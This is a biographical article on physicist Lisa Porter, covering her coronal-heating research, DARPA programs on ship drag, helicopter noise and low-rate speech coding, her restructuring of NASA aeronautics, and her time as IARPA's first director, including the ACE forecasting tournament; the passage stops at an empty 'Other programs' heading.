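# Lisa Porter: a career in physics, NASA, IARPA and the Pentagon

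## Physicist and DARPA program manager, to 2005

Lisa J. Porter is an American physicist who has spent much of her career choosing and managing research for the US government. She earned a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1989 and a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford in 1994, then taught and did postdoctoral research at MIT. By 2002 she was a program manager at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays outside teams to try to develop risky military technology. In October 2005 Michael Griffin, then NASA's head, put her in charge of its aeronautics research. She left in February 2008 to become the first director of IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for all the US intelligence agencies. She moved to industry in 2012 as head of Teledyne Scientific & Imaging,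 and later joined In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology companies whose products US intelligence agencies can use. From the fall of 2018 until July 10, 2020, she was Griffin's deputy at the Pentagon research office, whose head is the Defense Department's chief technology officer. The two then founded a consulting firm, LogiQ.

### The heat of the Sun's corona

Porter wrote her Stanford thesis, "Wave heating of the solar corona", under the astrophysicist Peter Sturrock. The corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, is hotter than a million degrees, while the visible surface is at about 5,800. Heat does not flow by itself from a cooler body to a hotter one, so something other than conduction has to carry the energy up. Katsiyannis, Williams and colleagues (2003), in *Eclipse observations of high-frequency oscillations in active region coronal loops*, sort the popular explanations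 into two groups. Either the magnetic field repeatedly breaks and rejoins in many tiny flares, or waves travel through the magnetized gas and release their energy there as heat.

The churning gas under the Sun's surface has more than enough energy to heat the corona. But a wave heats the corona only if it dies out there, and many waves would pass through nearly intact, which is a problem for the wave theory. In two papers in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1994, Porter, James Klimchuk and Sturrock calculated how quickly slow and fast waves that compress the gas, much as sound does, would lose energy. According to a summary by Katsiyannis and colleagues, slow waves could supply enough heat under certain conditions if each oscillation took 100 seconds or less, while fast waves had to oscillate at least about once a second.

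The second limit gave observers something definite to look for, but few instruments could photograph the corona that quickly. During the total eclipse of August 1999, Pasachoff, Babcock and colleagues searched for flickering at around one cycle per second, as described in *Short-Period Waves That Heat the Corona Detected at the 1999 Eclipse* (2002). In images of the same eclipse taken at 44 frames a second, Katsiyannis and colleagues found twenty small areas that brightened and dimmed every four to seven seconds. That is too slow for heating by fast waves if Porter's limit is right, and the team preferred an explanation based on a third type, the Alfvén wave, which shakes the magnetic field sideways.

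The question is still open. Three-dimensional simulations with Alfvén waves can reproduce the temperature of the quiet corona, but only if they leave out its fine structure. Simulations that include differences in density across the magnetic field have not accounted for the hotter loops above active regions. Porter worked on the subject only briefly. A later review, *On Solving the Coronal Heating Problem*, cites two more papers that she and Klimchuk published in 1995, one of them in *Nature*, and by then she had changed fields.

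### From MIT to DARPA

Porter lectured in MIT's nuclear engineering department while doing postdoctoral research on the computer modeling of materials, according to *Advance Policy Questions for Lisa Porter*, her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before her Pentagon confirmation. She won a student chapter's teaching award at MIT in 1996. In 2008, NASA credited her with more than 25 publications, on subjects that also included plasma physics, explosives detection and vibration control in flexible structures.

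The years after MIT are harder to date, and the official biography published by the House Armed Services Committee (2018) omits them. Riverside Research, a nonprofit whose board she joined in 2020, lists her employers in order: MIT from 1994, the Institute for Defense Analyses (which studies technical questions for the Pentagon), the contractor Logos Technologies, and DARPA. OODA Loop's *Lisa Porter On Innovation, Technology, Security and Lessons in Leadership* adds that she worked as a researcher on DARPA-related projects before she became a program manager.

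Porter told the Senate that she had spent "over 10 years" in government, beginning at DARPA, before she went to Teledyne in 2012. Taken literally, that puts her arrival at DARPA in early 2002 at the latest, and a DARPA press release of July 31, 2002 lists her as a contact. Her time at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Logos therefore falls between 1996 and 2002. She was still the contact for a DARPA program in July 2004. By October 2005, when SpaceNews reported her NASA appointment, she had served as Griffin's senior adviser on aeronautics. The Defense Department awarded her its Medal for Exceptional Public Service in 2005.

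### How a DARPA program works

DARPA has no laboratories. It hires program managers, usually for a few years, and each of them proposes programs with a stated goal and an end date. The manager publishes a call for proposals, picks teams from universities, companies and government laboratories, and decides during the program which teams have made enough progress to continue. When the program ends, the teams disperse, and another part of government or industry has to take up whatever worked.

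DARPA's *BAA04-35 Proposer Information Pamphlet (PIP)*, the instructions to bidders for Porter's speech program, offered winning teams twelve months of work, with later periods priced in advance as options. An outside company, ARCON, tested every team's system, and DARPA used the results in deciding whether to take up the options. Interim tests at six and eighteen months let the program manager see problems early and change course. Proposals that covered only one component, with no route to a field prototype, would score badly. Porter later used this model at IARPA.

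She inherited one of her DARPA programs and was the named contact for two others. The work on ships and helicopters was based on the same premise, that a computer model built from the physics would let engineers try out designs they could not afford to build one by one.

### Friction on ships

DARPA's *Friction Drag Technologies* (2000), the original call for proposals, lists Parney Albright as the contact, so Porter took the program over later. The program aimed to cut the friction between hull and water by at least 30 percent, and preferably by 50, with a method that would suit many kinds of hull. DARPA expected to spend up to $10 million on it in the first two fiscal years.

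A moving hull drags a layer of water along with it, and small vortices in that layer mix the flow and add to the resistance. According to DARPA's *Breakthrough Could Lead to Reduced Drag for Ships* (2002), researchers had known for decades that releasing polymers (long-chain molecules) or microscopic air bubbles into the flow could cut friction on flat plates by as much as 80 percent in the laboratory, but nobody had made either work on a ship. The program set out to simulate the turbulence in full detail on a very small scale, use the results to set up coarser models that average over the smallest swirls, and then check those models against a large experiment. By mid-2002 the teams had simulated realistic polymers in turbulent flow for the first time. Small experiments with 30-micron bubbles had also confirmed an old suspicion that bubbles reduce drag only inside a very thin layer next to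 the wall.

Porter, who then had fourteen teams, was cautious about the benefits of reducing friction. She told Williams (2002), in *Breakthrough Could Lead to Faster Ships*, that a 60 percent cut in friction would reduce a ship's total drag, and so the fuel needed for a given voyage, by about 30 percent, but would increase its speed by only 12 to 13 percent. Her speed figure is correct, because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so with the same engines speed would increase by a factor of (1/0.7)^(1/3), or about 1.13. Her estimate that a ship could go 30 percent further on the same fuel was too low, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. She said that some people imagined going from 30 knots to 100, but that reducing friction could not physically achieve this. In 1999 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, had looked at a 75-knot transport ship and concluded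 that friction would have to fall by a factor of three or four.

She also defended the slower approach of working out the theory first. Researchers did not know the best bubble size, where to put the injectors, or whether to combine bubbles with polymers. "We can't answer those questions if we don't understand the physics," she said.

The big experiment was planned for the Navy's Large Cavitation Channel, a 1.4-million-gallon water tunnel in Memphis. *Bubble friction drag reduction in a high-Reynolds-number flat-plate turbulent boundary layer* (2006) reported the results, which were mostly discouraging for microbubbles. The researchers injected air under a plate 12.9 meters long at water speeds of 6, 12 and 18 meters per second. At the lowest speed, the bubbles merged into a nearly continuous film and friction almost vanished. At the two higher speeds, the flow pushed the bubbles away from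 the plate, and the benefit disappeared within a few meters of the injector. Twelve meters per second is about 23 knots, within the range of 20 to 25 knots that Porter had given for a typical military crossing, so a ship making such a crossing would need injectors all along its hull.

The air film worked better. *Bubble-induced skin-friction drag reduction...* (2008) reports further tests in the same channel, in which enough air formed a continuous layer that cut friction by more than 80 percent over the whole smooth plate, at speeds up to about 30 knots. The airflow required grows with approximately the square of the speed, and a rough surface needs about 50 percent more air. Later cost-benefit studies of air lubrication on ships put the net power saving as high as 20 percent, which is useful but well below the laboratory figures.

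DARPA has since returned to the problem with a new program on hull shapes and surfaces. In the announcement (DARPA, 2023), program manager Susan Swithenbank said that earlier research had reduced ship drag in smooth flow but not in fully turbulent flow. That seems to conflict with the air-layer results, which came from turbulent flow, unless she meant passive surfaces or working ships. The program described in DARPA's *Drag Reducing Architected Geometries* seeks only passive methods and excludes air and polymer injection.

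### Helicopter noise

Much of a rotor's noise starts as changes in air pressure on the blades, which travel outward as sound. The pressure changes because each blade meets a different wind at every point of its circle and passes through the wake of the others. The blade also bends and twists under the load, which alters the airflow again. According to DARPA's *Proposers Day Announcement* (2003), the main weakness of the existing computer models was that they did not accurately predict the pressure on the blade. The models relied on measurements from conventional rotors, so they were least reliable for the unusual shapes that might be quiet.

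Porter was the contact for DARPA's *Helicopter Quieting Program* (2004), a call for "truly predictive" design tools, with $7 million over three fiscal years. Flight International reported that in the 24-month first phase, a tool had to predict the pressures and twisting forces on the blades after one year, and the surrounding airflow and sound, including sound that travels toward the horizon, after two years. Later phases called for designing and flying a quiet rotor.

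Teams led by universities, and one from Teledyne, linked detailed simulations of the airflow to simulations of the flexing blade, so that each could correct the other. Lau, Obriecht and colleagues (2010) write in *Boeing-SMART Rotor Wind Tunnel Test Data Report for DARPA Helicopter Quieting Program* that the new methods predicted the airflow, blade loads and noise of rotors already in service significantly better than the older methods did.

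The harder test, on a rotor unlike those the modelers knew, came after Porter had left, under another manager, Dan Newman. In 2007 DARPA asked two of the university teams for blind predictions of how a Boeing rotor with small powered flaps in its blades would behave, before anyone ran it in the wind tunnel. Lorenz (2008), in *NFAC team puts novel helicopter rotor system to the test*, reported from the full-scale trials at NASA's Ames Research Center that the engineers expected some settings to make the rotor louder. They wanted to know whether the codes would predict that correctly too.

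Sim, Janakiram and colleagues found in the same joint tests that the flaps could reduce low-frequency noise toward the horizon by up to 6 decibels, which cuts the acoustic energy to about a quarter. Boeing had developed the flaps separately, so we can learn little about the codes from this result. A coupled simulation of the kind DARPA had paid for predicted the bending and twisting of these blades better than the older methods. But the rotor DARPA tested in the tunnel in 2008 was existing hardware, not the quiet blade designed with the new tools that the 2003 plan had promised for the later phases.

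### Speech at 300 bits per second

The third program, Advanced Speech Encoding, addressed the difficulty soldiers had talking by radio inside helicopters and armored vehicles. Military radios save capacity by sending a description of the voice instead of the sound wave. The description gives the pitch, whether the vocal cords are vibrating, and the rough shape of the spectrum, and the receiver rebuilds the speech from it. Loud noise distorts the description. On a standard test in which listeners tell rhyming words apart, scores were more than fifteen points lower in harsh military noise than in a quiet room.

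Porter's program tried sensors that barely register sound in the air. One used low-power radio waves to detect movement in the throat, and others picked up vibrations from the skin or bone. Tests in March 2004 used noise recorded from a Black Hawk helicopter, a Bradley fighting vehicle and urban combat. In the Bradley noise, the best system scored ten points above the military's standard coder, which ran at 2,400 bits per second. For the second phase, DARPA's *Advanced Speech Encoding (ASE) Phase 2* (2004) budgeted $19.8 million over five fiscal years and set a much steeper goal of 300 bits per second, an eighth of the standard rate. The pamphlet for bidders required that speech be at least as clear as the standard coder's in noise above 110 decibels and that listeners be able to recognize who was talking.

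A smaller part of the money went to research on silent speech. Researchers at NASA Ames had trained a classifier to recognize sixteen silently spoken words and digits with 92 percent accuracy, using muscle signals from the throat and under the tongue. DARPA set ten research questions, starting with where in the body the signal came from and how it varied between people, but did not ask for a device. It would start a separate program only if the answers were encouraging.

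The program met its main goal, at least for clarity. Obranovich, Kolek and colleagues report in *300 bps noise robust vocoder* (2010) that coders developed under the program by the company BBN produced more intelligible speech at 300 bits per second than the standard coder did at 2,400, in extremely harsh noise and in tests at an independent facility. Their method compares stretches of the noisy microphone signal with stored patterns of speech and of noise. DARPA had expected the improvement to come from the special sensors, but much of it seems to have come from better processing of an ordinary microphone's signal.

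## Restructuring NASA's aeronautics research, 2005 to 2008

Michael Griffin, the aerospace engineer who brought Porter to NASA, became the agency's administrator in April 2005. He had been president of In-Q-Tel and head of the space department at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. His main task was to carry out President George W. Bush's plan to return people to the Moon and eventually send them to Mars. Porter advised him on aeronautics until October 2005, when he put her in charge of the aeronautics directorate, which studies flight within the atmosphere.

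### The budget she inherited

The directorate's funding had been falling for more than a decade. Physics Today's *NASA aeronautics lacks money, relevance, NRC says* (2006) reports that an industry representative told Congress the funding was $1.54 billion in fiscal 1994. By fiscal 2004 it was a little over $1 billion, and for fiscal 2007 the White House proposed $724 million. *Statement by NASA Administrator Michael Griffin* (Griffin, 2006) presented a request of $16.8 billion for the whole agency, so aeronautics would have received about 4.3 percent.

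Congress added $60 million to an earlier budget request, apparently the one for fiscal 2006, which brought aeronautics to $912.3 million, according to AIN's *NASA Returning To Its Roots*. House appropriators also wanted to add $100 million to the 2007 figure, but even with that money, aeronautics faced a cut of about 7 percent.

Managers had adapted to the shortage in ways that harmed the research. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, interviewed NASA staff about how they ran their projects. Its report, *Aeronautics Innovation* (2006), described a habit known inside NASA as "slip and dip": managers oversold a project to win money in the yearly budget round, then stretched its schedule and lowered its goals. Nine of eleven projects in the latest plan for air traffic research had slipped by at least a year. Air traffic research groups at two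 NASA centers seemed not to know each other's work well. Members of Congress had also reserved $92 million of the 2005 aeronautics money for projects of their own choosing.

### Three principles and a pyramid

Porter announced her restructuring in January 2006 and gave three principles for it. NASA would master the core knowledge of aeronautics at every speed of flight and look after it for the nation. It would concentrate on research that suited its unique capabilities. It would also work on the fundamental research needs of the Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen, the government's planned overhaul of air traffic control.

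Porter (2007), in *NASA's New Aeronautics Research Program*, set out the four programs that followed from these principles:

- Fundamental Aeronautics covered subsonic airplanes, helicopters and other rotorcraft, supersonic flight and hypersonic flight, which is faster than about five times the speed of sound.
- Aviation Safety worked on aging aircraft, automatic detection of faults, cockpit systems, and controls that could recover an aircraft from an emergency.
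- Airspace Systems studied how to move more traffic through the sky and through airports.
- The Aeronautics Test Program looked after wind tunnels and other test facilities, which each NASA center had previously managed for itself.

Porter explained the plan with a pyramid of four levels. Physics and modeling formed the base. The second level was capabilities in single disciplines, such as acoustics or propulsion, and the third was methods that combined several disciplines. The design of whole systems was at the top. Needs would flow down the pyramid and knowledge would flow up. She told Flight International that anyone serious about revolutionary technology at the top had to "invest in foundational research" at the bottom.

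Her argument for the base was much the same as the one behind DARPA's helicopter program. Porter (2006), in *Statement of Lisa Porter before the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics*, told Congress that engineers had built their design tools from long experience with small improvements. These tools could guide further small improvements, but not the design of a radically new engine or airframe. New aircraft also had to meet requirements that often conflicted. For example, a larger engine fan can save fuel and reduce noise, but it adds weight and drag. She wanted physics-based tools that could account for all of these effects together.

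The program still had targets for complete aircraft. NASA wanted the next generation of conventional airliners to burn 15 percent less fuel than a Boeing 737 of the time, and a later generation, with a blended wing and body, to burn 25 percent less. The space program also needed the research, because the largest payload that could then be landed on Mars was about one metric ton, and a crewed mission would have to land 20 to 40.

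In the same testimony, Porter warned the office planning NextGen against overselling its goals. She said the planners had to change any goal that research showed to be infeasible, whatever the political pressure. She was describing much the same problem as "slip and dip". A manager who followed her advice would have had less to promise Congress at budget time.

### From roadmaps to contracts

NASA worked out the details of the new programs in four steps. From October 2005 to January 2006, staff set long-term goals and drew up ten-year roadmaps, which they checked with the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NextGen planning office. They presented the roadmaps publicly on January 12, 2006.

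The second step had begun a few days earlier, when NASA asked companies and others where they might cooperate on research before firms start competing over products. More than 100 organizations sent over 230 responses. NASA researchers at four centers then used these, along with comments from other agencies, to write detailed proposals. Between February and May, Porter had government experts from outside NASA review the proposals. They came from the Air Force, the Army, DARPA, the FAA, the NextGen office and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

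The last step was an open competition for work in areas where NASA wanted to strengthen its own expertise. It opened in May 2006 and drew more than 700 proposals. NASA picked 135 for contract negotiations, 99 of them in Fundamental Aeronautics. Of those 99, 37 were for hypersonics, 27 for subsonic airplanes, 23 for supersonics and 12 for rotorcraft.

Universities did much better than companies. According to NASA's *Restructured Aeronautics Program*, more than 110 universities and more than 120 companies and nonprofits bid, and 51 universities, 15 companies and 6 nonprofits won. Nearly half of the universities succeeded, compared with only about one in six of the other bidders. That is reasonable for a competition in foundational research, but it helps explain why industry was unhappy.

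### What ended, and the X-59

The return to basic research ended plans for a supersonic demonstrator with a quieter sonic boom. It also ended NASA's wider involvement in Access 5, a joint effort with industry to open ordinary airspace to unmanned aircraft.

Porter's directorate also stopped asking for the Boeing 757 that NASA's Langley center used as a flying laboratory. After she spoke to Langley's staff on May 30, 2006, the website NASA Watch reported that she had said NASA "does not need research aircraft". A NASA spokesman then sent the site's editor a transcript, which Cowing (2006) published in *What Lisa Porter Said*. She had said only that aeronautics had no specific need for the 757 and could do flight tests with the military, industry or other parts of NASA. NASA had not yet decided whether the agency as a whole should keep the plane. Cowing had relied on the memories of three employees,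 and complained that NASA had released the transcript only to correct him.

The supersonic demonstrator eventually came back in another form. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on the way down and reach the ground as a boom. This noise was a main reason the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Designers can shape an aircraft so that the shocks merge less strongly, but they first have to predict the shocks accurately. Porter's supersonics project worked on predicting them, using new computer models, better wind-tunnel methods, and a modified F-15 fighter for measuring how engine exhaust changes the shocks. Its partners included Gulfstream and Lockheed Martin.

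Lockheed Martin later built the X-59, NASA's low-boom research aircraft. Its first flight, on October 28, 2025, stayed below the speed of sound. In its budget charts, NASA (2025) listed the Low-Boom Flight Demonstrator as a project and requested $588.7 million for aeronautics in fiscal 2026. The largest share, $167.2 million, was for Integrated Aviation Systems, the program that includes flight demonstrators.

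The X-59 came nearly twenty years after Porter dropped the earlier plan, and its purpose is to find out how people on the ground react to a quieter boom, which better computer models alone could not have shown. It therefore offers at most limited support for her order of work, with prediction first and an aircraft afterward. The National Research Council was still concerned about the loss of flight testing in 2012, when Congress heard about its report *Recapturing NASA's Aeronautics Flight Research Capabilities* at the hearing described in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Overview of the NASA Aeronautics Research Mission Directorate Budget* (2012).

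### The dispute over what to fund

Jeffrey Shane, the Transportation Department's under secretary for policy, supported the restructuring. He told the House Committee on Science (2006) that it was a major change in support of NextGen, and credited Griffin and Porter with it.

The National Research Council's *Aeronautics Innovation* committee, however, argued in May 2006 against a program made up only of fundamental research. It thought the case for public money was strongest in air traffic management and in reducing the environmental effects of flying, but users in those areas needed "fairly well-proven technologies". A program that stopped before technologies reached that stage could soon lose its relevance and much of its support.

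A second Council report, the *Decadal Survey of Civil Aeronautics*, followed in June. NASA had commissioned it to learn what outside researchers thought the agency's priorities should be. Eighty-five experts from universities, industry and federal laboratories spent a year on it and agreed on a ranked list of 51 technical challenges for the next decade.

A House subcommittee discussed both reports on July 18, without NASA. Michael Romanowski of the Aerospace Industries Association said the new direction "largely eliminates" demonstrations and experimental aircraft, which could test what laboratories and computers could not. Stephen Merrill, who had directed the *Aeronautics Innovation* study, wanted NASA to keep supporting technology at different stages of development, "even if that means significantly fewer projects". Both statements appear in the House Science Committee Democrats' *National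 Academies Provides Solid Blueprint for NASA's Aeronautics Research Program* (2006).

The disagreement behind Merrill's condition was over how to use a smaller budget. NASA could develop a few technologies until a manufacturer would use them, or it could keep some expertise in every kind of flight and leave the later stages to others. Porter chose breadth. She expected, with some reason, that her program would cope better with changes in the yearly budget, since a research group can shrink and keep working while a half-finished experimental aircraft is of little use. But her choice relied on somebody else paying to turn the research into working technology, and the industry's representative was asking NASA to pay for that work.

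### The hearing of September 26, 2006

Porter replied before the same subcommittee in September. She said that the Council's 51 challenges were "closely aligned" with her restructured portfolio and that NASA's programs were "positioned better than ever" to do relevant research. Both quotations come from the committee's own account, which appeared in SpaceNews' *Science Committee Members Concerned About Aeronautics Budget Cuts*. According to the Democrats' account, in Energy Daily's *Democrats Question Wisdom of NASA Plans For Aeronautics Research Program* (2006), she also called current funding sufficient, but this is her opponents' paraphrase.

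Members of both parties doubted her. Ken Calvert, the Republican chairman, asked whether the country was risking its ability to produce advanced aircraft. Mark Udall, the senior Democrat, accepted that Porter was sincerely trying to "put the best face" on the situation, but said that NASA was dismantling capabilities it had built over ninety years. Two days later, *NASA aviation cuts could slow research* (2006) described a bipartisan group of more than 20 members who wanted the money restored. Roy Harris, a retired head of aeronautics at Langley, called the situation "almost criminal".

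The Council later checked how well NASA's research matched the survey, and its findings weaken Porter's claim. Meade (2008), in *NASA's Aeronautics R&D Program*, told Congress on behalf of the assessment committee that NASA was doing "a mixed job" on the 51 challenges. Staff had written most of the basic plans before the survey came out, and the portfolio as a whole did not seem to have changed direction afterward. The dates support this account, since NASA was due to approve its centers' proposals in May 2006, a month before the survey appeared. NASA's research did overlap with the survey, but so would almost any broad aeronautics program, given a list of 51 challenges. In a few cases the committee thought the plans so poorly conceived that the research would probably be ineffective. More often, NASA was doing little or no work on a task, or had set goals that were not ambitious enough.

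The assessment also partly defended NASA. The survey had ranked the challenges without considering their cost, and NASA could not have addressed all 51 thoroughly without a substantial budget increase. Meade's committee advised NASA to narrow its scope if the money did not come. Merrill had said something similar two years earlier, and I find this part of the criticism the most convincing, because Porter had kept the full range of subjects while the budget shrank.

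### The first presidential aeronautics policy

In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, Congress told the administration to develop a national policy with goals for aeronautics research through 2020. The administration was also to consider, among other things, how far NASA should concentrate on long-term, high-risk work. Porter co-chaired the interagency subcommittee that wrote the policy, which NASA described as the first presidential policy for aeronautics research and development. Bush signed it in December 2006.

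The House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA's Aeronautics R&D Program* (2008) lists the policy's seven principles, which cover mobility, national defense, safety, security, the workforce, energy and the environment. The policy also divided responsibilities among agencies and included guidelines for stable, long-term foundational research. A more detailed plan followed in December 2007, with objectives for the next five years, for five to ten years ahead, and for beyond ten years. A companion plan for test facilities was still unfinished in May 2008.

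NASA officials later cited the policy as evidence that the restructured program met national needs. That evidence is weak because the program's head had helped lead the group that wrote the policy. But the Council's assessment committee found the policy's principles consistent with the aims of its own survey, so the two sides disagreed less about aims than about how to achieve them.

### What her successor kept

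Jaiwon Shin, Porter's deputy, took over the directorate when she left for IARPA in February 2008. He told Congress in May that her three principles still guided the directorate's decisions (Shin, 2008, *Statement of Jaiwon Shin*). He kept all four programs and the open competition, which by the end of April had drawn more than 1,380 proposals and led to more than 327 awards.

He also defended her emphasis on publishing results openly. He said that talk of "technology transfer" led people to think about devices instead of the knowledge behind them. Meade's committee disagreed, at least about research meant to help American companies compete. It recommended getting those results to the companies more directly, so that foreign competitors would not receive them at the same time. Shin had new arrangements for getting research into use. Joint teams with the FAA had begun planning how to move NASA's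 air traffic research into service, and NASA had signed over 30 cooperation agreements with industry in the previous year.

Some flight testing continued under the new structure. NASA worked with Boeing and the Air Force to fly the X-48B, a small unmanned aircraft with a blended wing and body. But the committee assessing the program found few or no opportunities for flight tests in much of it, and thought this might make it harder to recruit staff.

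The budget kept falling. Congress provided $511.7 million for fiscal 2008, and the White House requested $446.5 million for 2009, about 13 percent less. Neither figure is comparable with the $724 million proposed for 2007, because NASA had moved overhead costs to another part of its budget.

When Porter left, Griffin said he had "served with no finer person" in 37 years in aerospace. NASA awarded her its Outstanding Leadership Medal in 2008.

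## First director of IARPA, then industry and In-Q-Tel, 2008 to 2018

On January 9, 2008, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced that Porter would be IARPA's first permanent director. According to its release, *DNI Names First Director of IARPA* (2008), Tim Murphy, the acting director since June 2007, would stay on as her deputy. ODNI had considered more than 40 candidates. Under the job description, the new director was to "lead a renaissance of innovation" in intelligence science and technology.

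### Why the agencies wanted their own funder

IARPA grew out of the effort, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to get the country's sixteen intelligence agencies to talk to each other, as Adee (2008) explains in *Q&A With: IARPA Director Lisa Porter*. Officials were also unhappy with the agencies' research. Defense One's *The future of intelligence* recounts a September 2006 speech by John Negroponte, then director of national intelligence. He said adversaries were improving quickly by using technology anyone could buy, which cost them nothing to develop, while the agencies put most of their investment into large, long programs that brought only small improvements.

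The plan nearly failed in Congress. ODNI gave formal notice of it in January 2007, and five months later the House intelligence committee passed a bill to block it. The committee feared that ODNI would take research money away from the individual agencies. It also complained that ODNI had said too little about how IARPA would work, how it would choose a director and how its discoveries would be put to use. ODNI then limited IARPA's scope and funding and got the go-ahead in October.

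IARPA began as a merger of three research units, from the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and imagery. It had a staff of about 80 and a classified budget that was certainly smaller than DARPA's $3 billion. Steve Nixon, its first acting director, said the merger had only combined existing money, and that each agency still had its own budget for more immediate needs.

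DARPA already paid for risky research, which was the obvious objection to IARPA. Nextgov's *NASA aeronautics official moves to new intell agency* (2008) suggested that IARPA might take over DARPA's intelligence projects, though none were moving for the time being. Porter told Adee that DARPA sometimes produced technology that intelligence agencies could use, but that this was often incidental. The Pentagon has to justify its spending by a defense mission, and some of what intelligence agencies need has no defense use. Intelligence agencies also work on different timescales, because much of their analysis is not tied to the pace of a military operation.

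When Adee asked for an example of an intelligence need that did not overlap with defense, Porter replied that the first ones she could think of were classified. Her argument about budgets is sound, but outsiders could not judge from it how large the gap was. Some of the programs that IARPA later made public dealt with how analysts reason, a problem specific to intelligence work. Others could easily have been DARPA programs, and one of them, on quiet drones, later led to a DARPA program.

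### Three offices

Porter inherited an organization in four parts, with names such as "special projects" and "exploratory research". In May 2008 she replaced them with three offices, each responsible for one kind of problem.

Smart Collection aimed to gather more useful information. Agencies tend to collect what they already know how to get, which Porter compared to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamppost because that is where the light is. She wanted models that could show agencies where else to look.

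The Office of Incisive Analysis dealt with information after it was collected. Analysts had far more material than they could read in time to inform decisions. The office looked for tools to sort it, and for ways to account for language and culture as well as the literal content.

Safe and Secure Operations covered computer security and quantum information science, which uses the behavior of single atoms and particles of light to compute or to protect messages. Porter called the quantum work "a very high-risk area".

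The plans changed somewhat over the next three years. In 2008, Porter's slides suggested using virtual worlds to make analysts more productive. By 2011 the slides no longer mentioned them, and Incisive Analysis had a new task, the "estimation and communication of uncertainty and risk". In an abstract that MIT News published for a talk in January 2012, Porter singled out unreliable data and cognitive bias, meaning systematic errors in judgment.

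She also wanted to attract researchers who had never worked with the intelligence agencies. IARPA's first offices were in a fenced and guarded NSA compound in College Park, Maryland. In 2009 it moved to a more accessible building in the University of Maryland's research park, a location officials had chosen before she arrived.

### The Heilmeier questions and other rules

Porter brought DARPA's way of running programs with her, including a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s. Anyone who wanted to start a program at IARPA had to answer them. Porter (2008), in *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA)*, a briefing from November of that year, listed them with her own follow-up questions. In paraphrase:

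1. What is the program meant to achieve?
2. How do people do this now, who are they, and where do their methods fall short? Does the proposer know the latest work and all the alternatives?
3. What is new in the proposed approach, and why should it work now when it has not before? Is it clearly better than the alternatives, and does a rough first analysis support it?
4. What would change if it worked, and why should anyone care?
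5. How much time and money will it take, and what are the "mid-term and final exams"? This included the plan, the measures of progress and the route by which an agency would start using the result.

IARPA would start a program only if it had both a good idea and a good person to lead it. As at DARPA, programs had end dates and their managers served limited terms. Each program needed a measurable goal, typically three to five years away, and any follow-on program had to compete with all other new proposals.

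IARPA was to choose research teams by open competition and have independent reviewers check the work. Porter accepted failure as long as the team had kept up its technical and managerial standards and fully documented the results, from which the next team could at least learn what not to try.

By June 2011 Porter was also warning companies that high-risk research was "not a free pass for stupidity" (Porter, 2011, *Overview to NDIA Small Business Conference*). The same briefing described smaller "seedling" projects of nine to twelve months, which tested whether an idea deserved a full program. These projects made the rules easier to follow, because few people can give a convincing rough analysis of an untried idea.

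### The forecasting tournament

One of the best-known programs from Porter's time is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), came out on June 30 and named Jason Matheny as program manager. It answers most of the Heilmeier questions almost point by point.

The aim was to make better forecasts of world events by combining the judgments of many analysts. Research had shown that a mathematical combination of many independent judgments is more accurate than individual experts or groups of experts who talk a question over. Plain averages and prediction markets, in which people trade bets on an outcome, had proved hard to beat. The new idea was to weight forecasters using data such as their past accuracy and style of thinking, but nobody had yet worked out how best to do this with detailed data on large numbers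 of people. If it worked, agencies would get earlier warnings, see where their analysts disagreed and be able to measure how accurate they were.

IARPA tested every team on the same questions, about 100 a year, such as whether a certain country would default on its debt. Each team recruited its own volunteers and could reward accuracy only with things like certificates or pins. The teams had to beat the plain average of forecasts from a separate group recruited by the government. The targets were an improvement of 20 percent in the first year, 35 in the second, 50 in the third and more than 50 in the fourth.

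For yes-or-no questions, the measure was the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a 60 percent improvement would lower that to 0.10.

Five teams competed from 2011, and the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best methods scored 60 percent better than the average of its own control group, who worked alone and without training, and 40 percent better than the other teams. Those methods were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts.

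The team had randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, so it could estimate what had helped. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and so did having them work in teams or prediction markets. Better recruitment accounted for roughly another 10 percent of the advantage over the other programs. The largest gain, 35 percent, came from the statistics. The team's formula moved the combined forecast away from 50 percent, for example from 70 to 90, because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, which makes their average too cautious. This adjustment is risky because, under the scoring rule, moving from 70 to 90 improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 80 percent of the time.

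The project also put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into special teams. These "superforecasters" did not fall back toward the average as lucky people do, although some experts had predicted they would. In the second year, their combined forecasts beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

These are the winning team's own figures, but an independent evaluator scored the tournament, and IARPA (2017) later released millions of the forecasts for study. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the improvement at about 70 percent, measured against the government's benchmark group. It also reports that four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, and that analysts were often reluctant to give numbers that someone could score. Many of the winning team's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week forecasting. Working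 analysts would rarely have that much time, so the agencies could not count on the same results.

Porter contributed by running an agency that would fund such a contest and by insisting on measurable targets. Matheny and the research teams did most of the design, and most of the results came after she left. Matheny later became IARPA's third director.

### Other programs

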